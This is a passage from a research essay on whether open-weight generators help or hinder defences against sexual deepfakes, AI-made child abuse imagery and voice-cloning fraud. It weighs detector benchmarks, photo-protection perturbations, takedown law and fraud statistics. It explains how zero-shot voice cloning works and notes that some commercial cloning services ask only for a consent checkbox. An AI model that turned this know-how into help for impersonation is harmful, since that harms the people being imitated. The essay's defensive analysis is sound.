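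Getting the examples is harder. Richings and colleagues retrained their detector on parts of the newer DeepSpeak version to see how much new material it needed. Starting again from a general image model worked best with videos of about 100 people or more, but adapting the old detector was better with only a few dozen new fakes. They point out that when defenders can't run the generator themselves, collecting its fakes as they circulate becomes the bottleneck in responding. Open weights remove that bottleneck, at least for the version the developer released, but defenders still have to collect fakes if an abuser has modified the model and kept the result private.

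The most ambitious attempt at continuous retraining comes from BitMind, a company that sells deepfake detection. Miyachi and Uys, who work at BitMind, evaluate its product in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). BitMind builds on an open competition that rewards some participants for supplying fakes, with a bonus for fakes that get past current detectors, and rewards others for submitting the best detector. The company then trains the winning detector further and deploys it.

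Miyachi and Uys tested three versions of a deepfake detector, each from a different date, on the same recent material. The fakes came from generators missing from the oldest version's training data, including the closed video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

| Version | AUC on images | AUC on video |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

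On images, most of the improvement came in the first nine weeks. The later versions had trained on other output from the same generator families, so the table shows how quickly the system catches up with generators it has samples from. It can't show how much of the gain came from new training data, because the detectors' design may also have changed.

In a second test, Miyachi and Uys ran the April versions on fakes that participants made in late June and early July 2026. The detectors caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. The set contained no real media, so the test could not measure a false positive rate. Most of the videos came from frontier commercial generators, which shows that an organised buyer can get a steady supply of new fakes from closed models without the weights.

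### Fakes in circulation

Fakes shared online are harder to detect than laboratory ones because they come from unknown tools and because platforms have often shrunk or compressed them. Such processing badly hurt the performance of the detectors that Gushchin and colleagues tested. The AUC of BitMind's image detector on one set of face swaps also fell, from 0.936 to 0.799, when the pictures were only 128 pixels across.

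One early test used Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated on social media in 2024. According to Miyachi and Uys, leading detectors with public weights had AUCs 45% to 50% lower on it than on academic benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy.

| Detector | AUC on images | AUC on video |
|---|---|---|
| Best public detector, as published | 0.56 | 0.63 |
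| Best public detector, retrained on part of the collection | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Best commercial detector in the original test | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| BitMind, April 2026 | 0.915 | 0.822 |

BitMind had up to two more years of data than the commercial detectors in the original test, and its lead over the best of them on images is within the margin of error. The second row is more useful for judging open release. Retraining on clips from social media brought a public video detector level with the commercial ones and required no access to the generators that made those clips.

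*OPENFAKE* (Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence that training data makes the difference. The OpenFake dataset contains almost a million fakes from recent open and closed generators and three million real pictures. The researchers trained the same kind of detector on this dataset and on two older ones, then tested all three on pictures from X, Reddit and Bluesky around the Canadian election of 2025. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most fakes and most of the pictures it flags are fake. The detector trained on OpenFake scored 0.86. The one trained on GenImage, whose fakes come almost entirely from older open models, scored 0.08, and the third scored 0.26.

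The test is probably somewhat too easy. Livernoche and colleagues found its 163 fakes by looking through more than 2,000 pictures themselves, so any fakes that fooled them were either labelled real or left out. Their experiment with 100 volunteers suggests they could have missed many. Each volunteer judged 12 real and 12 fake pictures, and 71% of their answers were right. They caught 88% of the fakes from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model from 2022, but only 49% of those from Google's closed Imagen 3, about what they would get by guessing. The OpenFake detector, which was trained on all six generators in the experiment, classified every picture correctly. So current detectors can be far better than people at spotting fakes from generators they were trained on.

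### What holds detectors back

Lack of access to model weights explains little of detectors' lag behind new generators. The public video detector that improved on Deepfake-Eval-2024 was trained on circulating clips, BitMind gets fresh fakes from closed generators, and repairing a detector's threshold takes 100 images. Open weights do make example fakes cheaper and quicker to get. That matters most for academics and small organisations, who can't pay for a competition like BitMind's, and for detecting new kinds of fake that appear first in open tools.

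The updates in these experiments took little computing, so computing isn't the main obstacle either. The harder part is keeping up the routine around retraining. Someone has to notice a new kind of fake, collect and label examples, retrain the detector, check its false positive rate and release the new version. A research group that publishes a detector and moves on to its next project does none of this, which probably explains much of the gap between public and commercial detectors.

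Even an up-to-date detector may not be accurate enough for the job. Miyachi and Uys report that BitMind's detector catches 58% of fake images and 24% of fake videos on Deepfake-Eval-2024 when its thresholds are set to flag only 1% of real items. At those thresholds, a platform that scans every upload would miss about three-quarters of such fake videos, and because fakes are rare, most of its alarms could still be false. The detector may still be useful to a newsroom checking one suspicious clip.

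Miyachi and Uys also acknowledge that an independent audit of publicly available tools, including BitMind's, found low recall in practice. None of these studies examined how often platform moderators, journalists or government staff ran a detector, how they responded to its alarms, or how long they kept using an outdated version. The lag in the laboratory, which a well-run system can cut to a few months, is therefore a lower bound on the lag for people targeted by deepfakes.

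## What happened to image abuse in the meantime?

While researchers were improving detectors, other people were using open image generators to make sexual pictures of real women without their consent, and pictures of child sexual abuse. People made fake nudes with Photoshop before AI, but Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, let anyone run a capable generator on their own computer and adapt it without a company monitoring its use.

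### Models of real people

Nobody can count the images people make at home, so Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted the models used to make them. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". A variant is an open generator that someone has trained further, in this case to depict a particular person. People had downloaded these variants about 14.9 million times since the site's launch in November 2022. In December 2024, the last month in the data, users uploaded almost 2,400 such variants.

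Hawkins and colleagues then examined 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open generator, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They read each variant's name and description to judge whether it was meant to depict a real person. About 2,080 were, and 96% of those depicted women. Some of the people targeted on Civitai were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

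These figures don't measure how many sexual images exist or how many people appear in them. One download can lead to thousands of pictures or none, and the team didn't run any of the models. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the Celebrity variants "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but Civitai's rules gave them a reason to understate sexual content. The count also leaves out anything people share privately. Some of the increase must come from Civitai's own growth.

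The release of Flux in August 2024 provides stronger evidence. Uploads of Celebrity variants jumped that month, even though Stable Diffusion had been free to download for two years. Variants of real people made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion sample but 29% of the Flux sample, and by December the share among Flux variants on Civitai was 44%. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to Flux making better pictures and being cheaper to adapt. They rely on timing and can't rule out other causes, but it seems a new open release can add a lot of abuse even when an older one is already available.

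Video seems to be following the same path. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI video online comes disproportionately from a few open models, including Wan 2.x and HunyuanVideo, and that people share variants of them mostly through a few sites such as Civitai. The HunyuanVideo family also supplied the 71 clips that improved the detector GenD-PE so much, so defenders and abusers were using the same models at about the same time.

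### Child abuse imagery

The best regular figures on AI-made child abuse imagery come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation with legal permission to search for such material and assess it. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025. That is 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which sounds modest. The mix changed far more than the total, as we can see by combining these figures with those in the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*:

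| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 |
| Still images | about 7,000 | about 4,600 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |

The number of still images fell by about a third, while the number of videos rose from almost none to thousands. This fits IWF analysts' impression that people making this material had moved from stills to video. The IWF placed 65% of these videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw.

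The IWF cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so the 260-fold rise in videos it found may not reflect how much production grew. The figures probably understate the problem, because analysts record an item as AI-made only when its source or metadata indicates this, and they can't see what people keep offline or share over encrypted networks. AI-made material is still a small share of all the child abuse imagery the IWF deals with.

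The IWF calls open-source systems offenders' "tool of choice" because they run on the offender's own machine, where nobody moderates or monitors them. Its analysts have seen members of dark-web forums warn one another against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear that the company could trace them, and some forums ban people who try hosted models. In December 2025, analysts found 202 adapted models on one forum, some trained to reproduce the likeness of known victims. The IWF also says that several open video models released in 2025 quickly became popular with offenders, and that this may have contributed to the rise in video.

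People on such forums are likely to be more careful about anonymity than most offenders, so their preferences may not be typical. But the reason they give for choosing open models is the feature that distinguishes those models from closed ones, so this is better evidence about the effect of openness than any of the totals.

### Fakes that deceive nobody

A detector helps when the harm comes from someone believing a fake, but sexual deepfakes often do harm without deceiving anyone. If a girl's classmates pass round a sexual deepfake of her, she is humiliated whether or not they think it is real, and a label or watermark identifying the picture as AI-generated doesn't remove it from their phones. The IWF cites a study by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT in which at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes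 in the past year.

Detectors could still help the police. Investigators who find new abuse imagery need to know whether a real child is in danger, and the IWF warns that synthetic material takes time they need to rescue children. Its analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know the event never happened. Defendants may also claim that genuine footage is AI-made.

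Open generators help people building detectors mainly by providing an unlimited supply of example fakes, but that benefit isn't available for image abuse. Making this material is a crime in Britain, even for researchers. They could train a detector on lawful pictures from the same generators. This might work, since a decoder leaves traces whatever the subject, but it might also fail, as detectors often do when images differ from their training data.

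### Protecting photographs in advance

The defence that has benefited most from open weights is meant to stop a generator from using a person's photograph at all. PhotoGuard, Mist and similar tools make changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice but disrupt a generator's ability to edit or imitate it. The owner has to apply these changes before posting the photograph.

In the simplest version, the software picks an unrelated target picture y and looks for a set of small changes δ to the photograph x that minimises

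‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖²

where E is the generator's encoder. The software runs the photograph through the encoder, works out how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the distance to the target, nudges every pixel in the helpful direction, and repeats. A cap on δ keeps the changes invisible. For example, it may allow each colour value to move by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255. A person then sees the original photograph, but the encoder produces numbers close to those for the target, so the generator's edit goes wrong.

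Calculating those small changes requires the encoder's weights, because the defender has to work backwards through its computations. To protect a photograph from a closed generator, a defender usually has to calculate the changes on an open model and hope they also work on the closed one.

Often they don't carry over. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, describe "defense silos", in which protection made for one type of generator fails completely on another. Simply combining the calculations for two types doesn't work well, because the nudges that disrupt one are largely unrelated to those that disrupt the other. Their solution is to add up the distances for several models, each measured in that model's own internal description of the picture:

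Σ wₖ ‖Φₖ(x + δ) − Φₖ(y)‖²

where Φₖ is the part of model *k* that extracts those descriptions and wₖ is the weight given to that model. They argue that different models describe similar pictures in similar ways at this level, so the nudges reinforce one another. To cover a new type of generator, a defender adds its extractor to the sum, which again is straightforward only if the weights are public.

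The most thorough comparison of these tools is a benchmark by Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026), who tested seven methods on eight public generators that edit or swap faces. One of their measures is how much less the fake resembles the person because of the protection:

score = 1 − d₀ / d₁

Here d₀ is the distance that face-recognition software measures between the person's real face and the face in a fake made from the unprotected photograph, and d₁ is the same distance when the photograph is protected. A score of 0 means protection made no difference, and 0.5 means it doubled the distance.

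When Baek and colleagues used a standard method to calculate protective changes to photographs against the face-swap tool SimSwap, the method scored 0.44 on SimSwap itself. The same protected photographs scored less than 0.01 on BlendFace, another face-swap tool. The method scored 0.38 when they calculated the changes against BlendFace instead, so BlendFace wasn't especially resistant. Calculating against two generators at once helped somewhat, but the scores on the four other generators in that test were still 0.11 or lower.

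Diffusion models, which now dominate image generation, are harder to disrupt because their repeated noise removal also erases many of the small changes. The standard method scored only about 0.04 on two diffusion-based face-swap tools, even with full access to their weights.

The benchmark also weakens the case that defenders need a generator's weights for this. One of the methods, NullSwap, doesn't use the generator and instead interferes with how software extracts a person's identity from a photograph. Averaging the published scores over all eight generators gives 0.42 for NullSwap and 0.39 for the best method that used weights. NullSwap ranks much lower on other measures because it barely changes the rest of the picture. But for a victim of sexual deepfakes, a fake that no longer looks like her is a good outcome, even if it is convincing.

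The eight generators don't include Stable Diffusion or Flux, so the benchmark can't show how well these methods would work against the variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Compressing or blurring a photograph also weakened some of the protections, and social networks routinely compress uploads. A more basic problem is that a photograph's protection stays the same once it is online, while abusers can switch to another generator or wait for a new one. They can also use older photographs that were never protected. Baek and colleagues warn that many current methods give people a false sense of security, which seems fair.

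### Filtering the training data

A developer can make a generator worse at producing sexual images by removing such images from its training data. Developers of closed models can also block requests and check outputs. Anyone running an open model can switch such filters off, but making up for the missing training data is harder.

How much harder is uncertain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, which comes mostly from language models. Filtering a whole technical field out of the training data, such as the biology relevant to weapons, has made some models much more resistant to later retraining. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper puts the improvement at about tenfold over earlier methods that modify a finished model. Filtering has worked less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic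 language. Sexual imagery could resemble either case, and an abuser may be able to supply some of the missing examples. Removing only illegal pictures isn't enough, because generators can combine concepts learned separately. A developer therefore also has to decide what to do about lawful pornography.

Casper and colleagues also checked what developers report about their safeguards. They read the technical documents for six image and video generators that earlier research had linked to deepfakes: Stable Diffusion 1.x, Flux, Wan 2.x, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video. Only the documents for Flux and Wan mention filtering training data for safety, in one to three sentences. None of the documents mention training the model to resist tampering, testing how easily users could retrain it for harm, releasing it in stages, or tracing its later variants. By comparison, the documents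 for six of ten popular open language models at least mention safety filtering.

OpenAI and the makers of Grover both held back their largest text generators in 2019. Strikingly, the developers' documents for the generators now most associated with sexual deepfakes don't mention a staged release that would have given defenders a similar head start. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may do things it doesn't write about. The Flux document they used also came out after the period that Hawkins and colleagues studied.

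Releasing weights openly can't speed up this defence, because the developer has to filter the training data before the weights exist. Outsiders can test the resulting model more easily if it is open, but by then the developer can't recall it. The British government has moved to let approved bodies such as the IWF test whether models can produce child abuse imagery, and they could do so before release.

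### Takedown, matching and removal laws

Sites that host models are an obvious place to intervene because most people get their variants from a few of them. In late 2024, Hugging Face's rules already banned content that depicts people without their explicit consent, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 such variants there. In the same sample, they found nearly 1,900 on Civitai, which banned sexual pictures of real people on its pages but had no clear rule against models that could produce them.

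Enforcement made a visible difference where Civitai took it seriously. The site banned photorealistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there built to make such images. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery and removing five to ten models a month. Enforcement could probably also reduce the supply of celebrity variants, since one user had uploaded 975 of them. But some of the trade continues beyond the hosting sites' reach, as the 202 models on the dark-web forum show.

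Platforms that host pictures rely heavily on matching. They compare a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of images that a hotline or the police have already confirmed as illegal. The fingerprint changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so matching catches copies with little computation and few false alarms. But platforms can't block copies of a newly generated picture until someone has found it and an analyst has assessed it. Matching can therefore limit the spread of any one picture, but it can't keep up with a generator that produces new ones in seconds.

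Removal laws also work after publication and one picture at a time. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, when victims report them. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing it in May 2026, according to *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026), a weekly bulletin from Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection. Later that month, nearly four years after the release of Stable Diffusion, Resemble AI reported the first federal charges under the Act over AI-made nudes.

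Criminal law on child abuse imagery is further along but uneven. The IWF counts 45 American states that explicitly outlaw AI-made or AI-edited material, while the European Union had no uniform ban when the IWF reported in March 2026. Europol coordinated 25 arrests across 19 countries in 2025 and said the lack of national laws had made the investigation exceptionally difficult. Britain was then close to passing a bill that would make it a crime to possess or supply a model designed to generate such imagery. That approach suits open weights better than removing pictures does, because it targets the model file that people share and reuse.

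These measures depend on hosts that enforce their rules, analysts who can look at the material, and legislators. They did not require access to a generator's weights. Open release may have made them more urgent, but it did not make them easier to carry out.

### Grok and the limits of closed models

Abuse on this scale doesn't require open weights. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generates images on xAI's servers, and in 2026 it became the best-known source of sexual deepfakes. The Tom's Guide article *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports in its headline that Grok was linked to most of the attacks tracked by Resemble AI.

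The underlying figure is instead a share of files. Resemble AI collected 1,760 news reports from the first half of 2026 and grouped them into 821 incidents, involving some 3.46 million files. Grok accounted for 87% of the AI-generated files that Resemble AI could count and attribute to a tool. Begeek's *Grok* (2026) also gives 87% as a share of files, and reports that only 137 of the 821 incidents were sexual. A share of files can be very different from a share of incidents. If one incident produced three million pictures and each of the other 820 produced one, the tool behind the first would account for over 99.9% of the files and about 0.1% of the incidents.

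The tracker also counts only incidents that journalists write about. According to Voronoi, Resemble AI's tracker for 2025 worked the same way, reducing 3,253 news stories to 1,567 incidents. A famous company's chatbot makes headlines around the world when it produces sexual pictures of celebrities, while someone using an open model at home usually leaves nothing for a reporter to find. So the tracker shows that a closed model with weak safeguards can produce abusive images in huge numbers, but it can't show whether closed models cause more abuse than open ones.

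Later events show how a closed developer can act against abuse. In July 2026, xAI sued one of its users for allegedly making child abuse imagery and sexual images of people without their consent. According to Resemble AI, the complaint says that in 2026 xAI had suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent over 73,000 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that xAI credits its tips with contributing to at least 244 arrests. These are the company's claims in its own lawsuit, but they suggest that many offenders use hosted models despite the advice on forums, and the developer of an open model couldn't have identified those users.

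Other companies can also put pressure on the developer of a closed model. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexual deepfakes, according to an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform. Keeping a model closed makes it possible to stop this kind of abuse, but only if the developer is willing to do so.

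## Have defences against cloned voices kept up?

Unlike most sexual deepfakes, fraud with a cloned voice works only if someone believes the fake. A caller who sounds like a grandson under arrest or a finance director with an urgent invoice needs the victim to pay before checking. Defenders can try to detect synthetic speech, or they can require more than a familiar voice before money is sent. Open models have helped a good deal with detection but very little with adding such requirements.

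### From a few seconds of speech to a voice

Older text-to-speech systems used a small set of voices, recorded in a studio by professional actors. Most recent research systems can imitate a new speaker from one short recording. Researchers call this "zero-shot" cloning because the system adapts to the speaker while it runs, without changing its weights (King, 2026, *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*).

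One common voice-cloning design handles speech much as a language model handles text. A neural audio codec converts recordings into sequences of codes from a fixed set, and the model trains on many speakers' recordings to predict the next code from the text and the preceding codes. To clone a voice, a user supplies a short sample of it and the text to be spoken. The model continues the sample as if it were the start of a longer recording. Recordings rarely change speaker halfway through, so the most likely continuation is in the same voice. The codec's decoder then turns the new codes into sound. A few seconds of audio are enough because the model has already learned how voices differ, and the sample only has to supply the characteristics of the new one.

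Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. It keeps the speaker's words but replaces their voice, and some tools do this fast enough for a live call.

King thinks the term "voice cloning" probably comes from a project published in 2012 that made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. That use is still one of the best arguments for making the technology widely available.

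### Open, withheld and withdrawn models

| Date | Model | Developer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Voicebox | Meta | Withheld |
| Autumn 2023 | XTTS | Coqui | Open weights |
| March 2024 | Voice Engine | OpenAI | A small group of partners |
| April 2024 | OpenVoice v2 | MyShell | Open weights |
| October 2024 | F5-TTS | Academic team in China | Open weights |
| August 2025 | VibeVoice | Microsoft | Open weights, then withdrawn |
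| January 2026 | Qwen3-TTS | Alibaba | Open weights |

In 2023, Meta withheld Voicebox, a model that could imitate a voice from two seconds of audio, citing the risk of misuse. Before the end of the year, anyone could download the second version of XTTS, which needed about six seconds. XTTS may not have been as good, but Meta's decision kept free voice cloning from the public for only a few months. ElevenLabs had already opened its cloning service to paying customers in January.

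Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech generator, in August 2025 and disabled its code page within weeks, after finding that people were using the model in ways the company hadn't intended. Copies stayed in circulation. In July 2026, *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) introduced a detection benchmark built to represent current threats, with VibeVoice as one of its ten speech generators.

### What detection gained

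The best-known shared tests of speech detectors come from ASVspoof, a series of challenges started in 2015 to protect voice-login systems. According to *AffectDF* (2026), the 2019 edition contained fakes from 19 systems, the 2021 edition sent recordings through real telephone and internet lines, and the latest, ASVspoof 5, has fakes from 32 systems. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report in *ASVspoof 5* that outside contributors made the fakes for that edition and tested them on stand-in detectors first.

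A contest like ASVspoof needs recordings from many generators, but contributors don't have to publish the generators. ASVspoof is therefore more like the GPT-2 outputs that OpenAI shared in 2019 than like an open release, although contributors can use open tools.

The *MLAAD* dataset (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2024) depends on open weights much more directly. Its synthesisers come from Hugging Face and from Coqui, the company behind XTTS. The first version, in January 2024, covered 21 models, and by September 2026 the dataset covered 205 models and 54 languages. Nobody had to negotiate access to each model. Two of the dataset's creators worked at Coqui, so the company that openly released a capable cloning model also helped build the training data for detecting its output.

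Müller and colleagues tested the first version of MLAAD by training three kinds of detector on it and on three other datasets. Training on MLAAD gave the best accuracy on four of the eight test sets, and training on ASVspoof 2019 gave the best accuracy on the other four. The data from 21 open synthesisers therefore complemented the older collection but did not replace it. The team hasn't repeated the test with the larger versions.

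Researchers can also use open components in place of closed generators. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that most generators built on neural codecs are proprietary, so researchers pass real speech through a codec's encoder and decoder and train detectors on the result. The re-encoded speech carries the decoder's traces, as does a photograph passed through an image generator's decoder.

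This substitute has a drawback that the picture version mostly lacks. Phone and internet services may use neural codecs to transmit genuine speech, and a detector that has learned to recognise the codec may flag a real caller as fake. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) found evidence of this problem. Its detectors made more errors on re-encoded speech when their training data included output from a speech generator that used the same codec than when the codec was new to them.

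### The equal error rate

Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate, or EER. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real recordings wrongly flagged equals the share of fakes missed. At that threshold, a detector with an EER of 5% would misclassify 50 of 1,000 real recordings and 50 of 1,000 fakes. Perfect detection gives an EER of 0% and guessing gives 50%.

The equal error rate (EER) can mislead anyone who plans to use the detector. A bank with mostly honest callers can't tolerate wrongly flagging 5% of them, so it will choose a threshold with fewer false alarms and miss more fakes. The number of extra misses varies widely, even between test sets with similar EERs. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector built at Microsoft had an EER of 3.3% on one ASVspoof test set and 3.8% on another. With false alarms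 held to 1%, it missed 6.7% of the fakes in one and 33.8% in the other.

Finding the equal-error threshold also requires knowing which recordings are fake. Researchers have those labels for their test sets, but a bank doesn't have them for incoming calls.

VeriSpoof, an open-weight detector from November 2026, can fail badly when its usual threshold is applied to speech from new sources. In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) trained the stronger version on MLAAD and many other collections. It reached an equal error rate (EER) of 2.1% over 14 public test sets with a single threshold for all of them, compared with 9.5% for the next best open-weight detector from another team. But on a separate set of recordings that included languages from new sources, the same threshold flagged 92.9% of genuine Russian audiobook clips as fake. With a threshold set specifically for the Russian speech, the detector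 separated real from fake with an EER under 2%. Xiao and Dang recommend setting the threshold on genuine speech from wherever the detector will be used, which a bank can record without a generative model.

Xiao and Dang built VeriSpoof from an open speech-recognition encoder and a small open language model, and training the weaker version took about 14 hours on one graphics card. As with pictures, open models that analyse material were at least as useful as open models that generate it. The stronger version's largest gains came on test sets whose makers also supply training data, so the 2.1% figure is a poor guide to how well it would detect speech from a generator that was not in its training data.

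### New synthesisers

Sharma and Wang tested eight unmodified published detectors on speech from ten generators, nearly all released or updated in 2024 or later. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29%, and four had rates of 47% or more. Of the two trained on ASVspoof 5, one was the best of the eight and the other did no better than guessing, so recent training data alone was not enough to ensure good performance.

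The test behind the overall figures was flawed because Sharma and Wang added noise, compression and other alterations to the fakes but not to the real recordings. A detector could therefore score well or badly by reacting to the alteration. White noise even improved the best detector's results. On unaltered clips, that detector's equal error rate was 26.7%, which is still far too high for a bank.

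Error rates vary more in other tests. Two detectors in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* had equal error rates (EERs) of 8% to 9% on ASVspoof 5 and 31% to 33% on speech from codec-based generators. Retraining cut the second figure to between 10% and 11%, but the retrained detectors did no better than guessing on ASVspoof 5 because their new training data contained only codec-based examples. An operator would have to train on a mix of old and new examples, as the makers of image detectors do.

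Newer cloned voices can be easier to detect than older ones. *RVCBench* (2026) tested detectors on older and newer versions of three cloning models, Fish, Higgs and MOSS. Across three of its detectors, the newer version was easier to detect in eight of nine comparisons and equally hard in the ninth. AASIST's equal error rate (EER), for example, fell from 34% on the older Higgs to 5% on the newer. Changes that make a voice sound better to people may leave clearer traces for software, or the newer model may happen to use a decoder whose output the detector already recognises.

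Commercial detectors do better than most free ones on recent synthetic voices. Podonos, a company that tests speech technology, scores detectors on 4,524 clips with hidden labels. Half the clips are fakes from about 25 recent systems. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) reproduce the October 2026 results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. They work for the top-ranked vendor, but the scores are Podonos's. The 18 commercial entries classified between 71% and 99.9% of clips correctly, while nine of the 11 downloadable detectors managed between 48% and 63%. Many of those nine were trained on the ASVspoof 2019 dataset, whose synthesisers date from before zero-shot cloning became widespread.

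The top scores probably overstate the detectors' accuracy. The real clips come from well-known public collections, vendors now run the detectors themselves and submit the answers, and each vendor sees its result before deciding whether to publish it. Still, the number of systems above 95% accuracy rose from two in May to 13 in October, partly because more vendors entered.

### Recordings from the wild

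Detectors have the most trouble with clips that people have posted and reposted. Li, Xue and colleagues (*ML-ITW*, 2026) collected real and fake speech of 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from seven social platforms. Eleven detectors tested on these clips had equal error rates between 40% and 50%. This agrees with Deepfake-Eval-2024, where the AUC of public audio detectors fell by about half.

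In a second experiment the team kept one detector design fixed and changed only its training data. These are some of the resulting EERs:

| Training data | ASVspoof 2019 | English clips from YouTube | ML-ITW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.15% | 7.3% | 49.4% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 16.9% | 14.4% | 42.9% |
| SpeechFake | 10.6% | 2.6% | 32.9% |
| SpoofCeleb | 20.8% | 3.6% | 27.7% |

The detector that was nearly perfect on its original test did no better than chance on the new clips. Training on SpoofCeleb, which is built from celebrity interviews instead of studio recordings, helped most. The team labelled some clips as fake because the speaker said something wildly out of character, which is a sensible rule, but some of those labels may be wrong. Even so, realistic background noise in the training data seems to matter at least as much as including output from the latest generator.

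### On the telephone

A phone call changes a voice before a detector can analyse it. *RTCFake* (2026) lists noise suppression, echo cancellation, compression and lost packets among the causes. It provides 600 hours of speech sent through popular calling platforms so that researchers can train detectors on the altered audio.

Compression by itself may be manageable. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports that one detector's equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 ranged from 2.9% to 4.5% across the compression methods and from 0.5% to 7.7% across the 16 kinds of fake.

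Delgado and colleagues ran the most realistic test. They had 80 people role-play honest and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre, using their own phones and cloning tools of their choice. Some fed the cloned voice straight into the call and others played it through a loudspeaker. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector the team judged best caught 88% of the voices fed straight in and 76% of those played through a loudspeaker. Expanding the training data with fakes sent through real phone calls generally helped more than switching to a much larger model. One system with 3.6 million parameters caught 89% of the voices fed straight in, slightly more than a system almost 90 times its size.

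Most of the cloned voices in that study's training data came from the closed systems ElevenLabs, Play.ht and OpenAI's Voice Engine, and a smaller share came from the open models Mars5 and YourTTS. The team also used open codecs and similar components to turn real recordings into hundreds of thousands of simulated fakes. Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI, could train a detector on Voice Engine when the public couldn't use it. A university or a small bank would have had a harder time getting that access, which is the strongest practical case for open speech models here.

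### The fraud record

The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, was the first in the series to count AI-related fraud separately. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports totals of 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and $893 million in losses. Those are about 2% of all complaints to the centre in 2025 and 4% of the $20.9 billion lost.

Cloned voices account for a small part of even the AI-related losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of those losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Fraud that used AI-written emails and cloned voices against businesses cost over $30 million. Fake calls from a relative in distress, the scam most people associate with voice cloning, cost a little over $5 million according to PPC Land, or about 0.6% of the AI-related total.

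The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, counts scams by type, not by the technology used. The FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses up nearly 20% to $3.5 billion. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* reports that losses had nearly tripled since 2020. Comparing that rise with the release dates of cloning models would be misleading because the FTC's figures cover texts, emails and search results as well as calls. For example, reports of scammers posing as government agencies rose 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls.

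These figures can't show how much fraud voice cloning causes. A victim who heard a sobbing grandson for ten seconds on a bad line rarely knows whether the voice was cloned, acted or partly imagined. The FBI says its AI figures may be too low because many victims don't notice AI, but some complainants may also blame AI for an ordinary trick. Many victims never report anything. No agency records which model made a voice, so the statistics can't separate the harm done with open models from the harm done with closed ones, or show whether harm grew faster after an open release.

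### Consent checks at commercial services

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published better evidence on closed models in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio using six companies' services. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required the user to tick a box confirming they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had checks that made misuse harder.

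A scammer in early 2025 therefore did not need to install an open model. The commercial product was easier to use and probably more convincing. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 volunteers judged clips from 138 speech generators in an online game. They recognised 61% of the fakes from commercial services, the lowest share for any family of generators, and 77% of those from a group of mostly open models that includes F5-TTS.

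Consumer Reports measured how easy abuse would be, not how much occurred. Its findings still count against the idea that keeping a model closed stops criminals from using it. As with Grok, the developers had the means to prevent abuse, but four of the six had hardly used them.

### What banks, phone companies and families do

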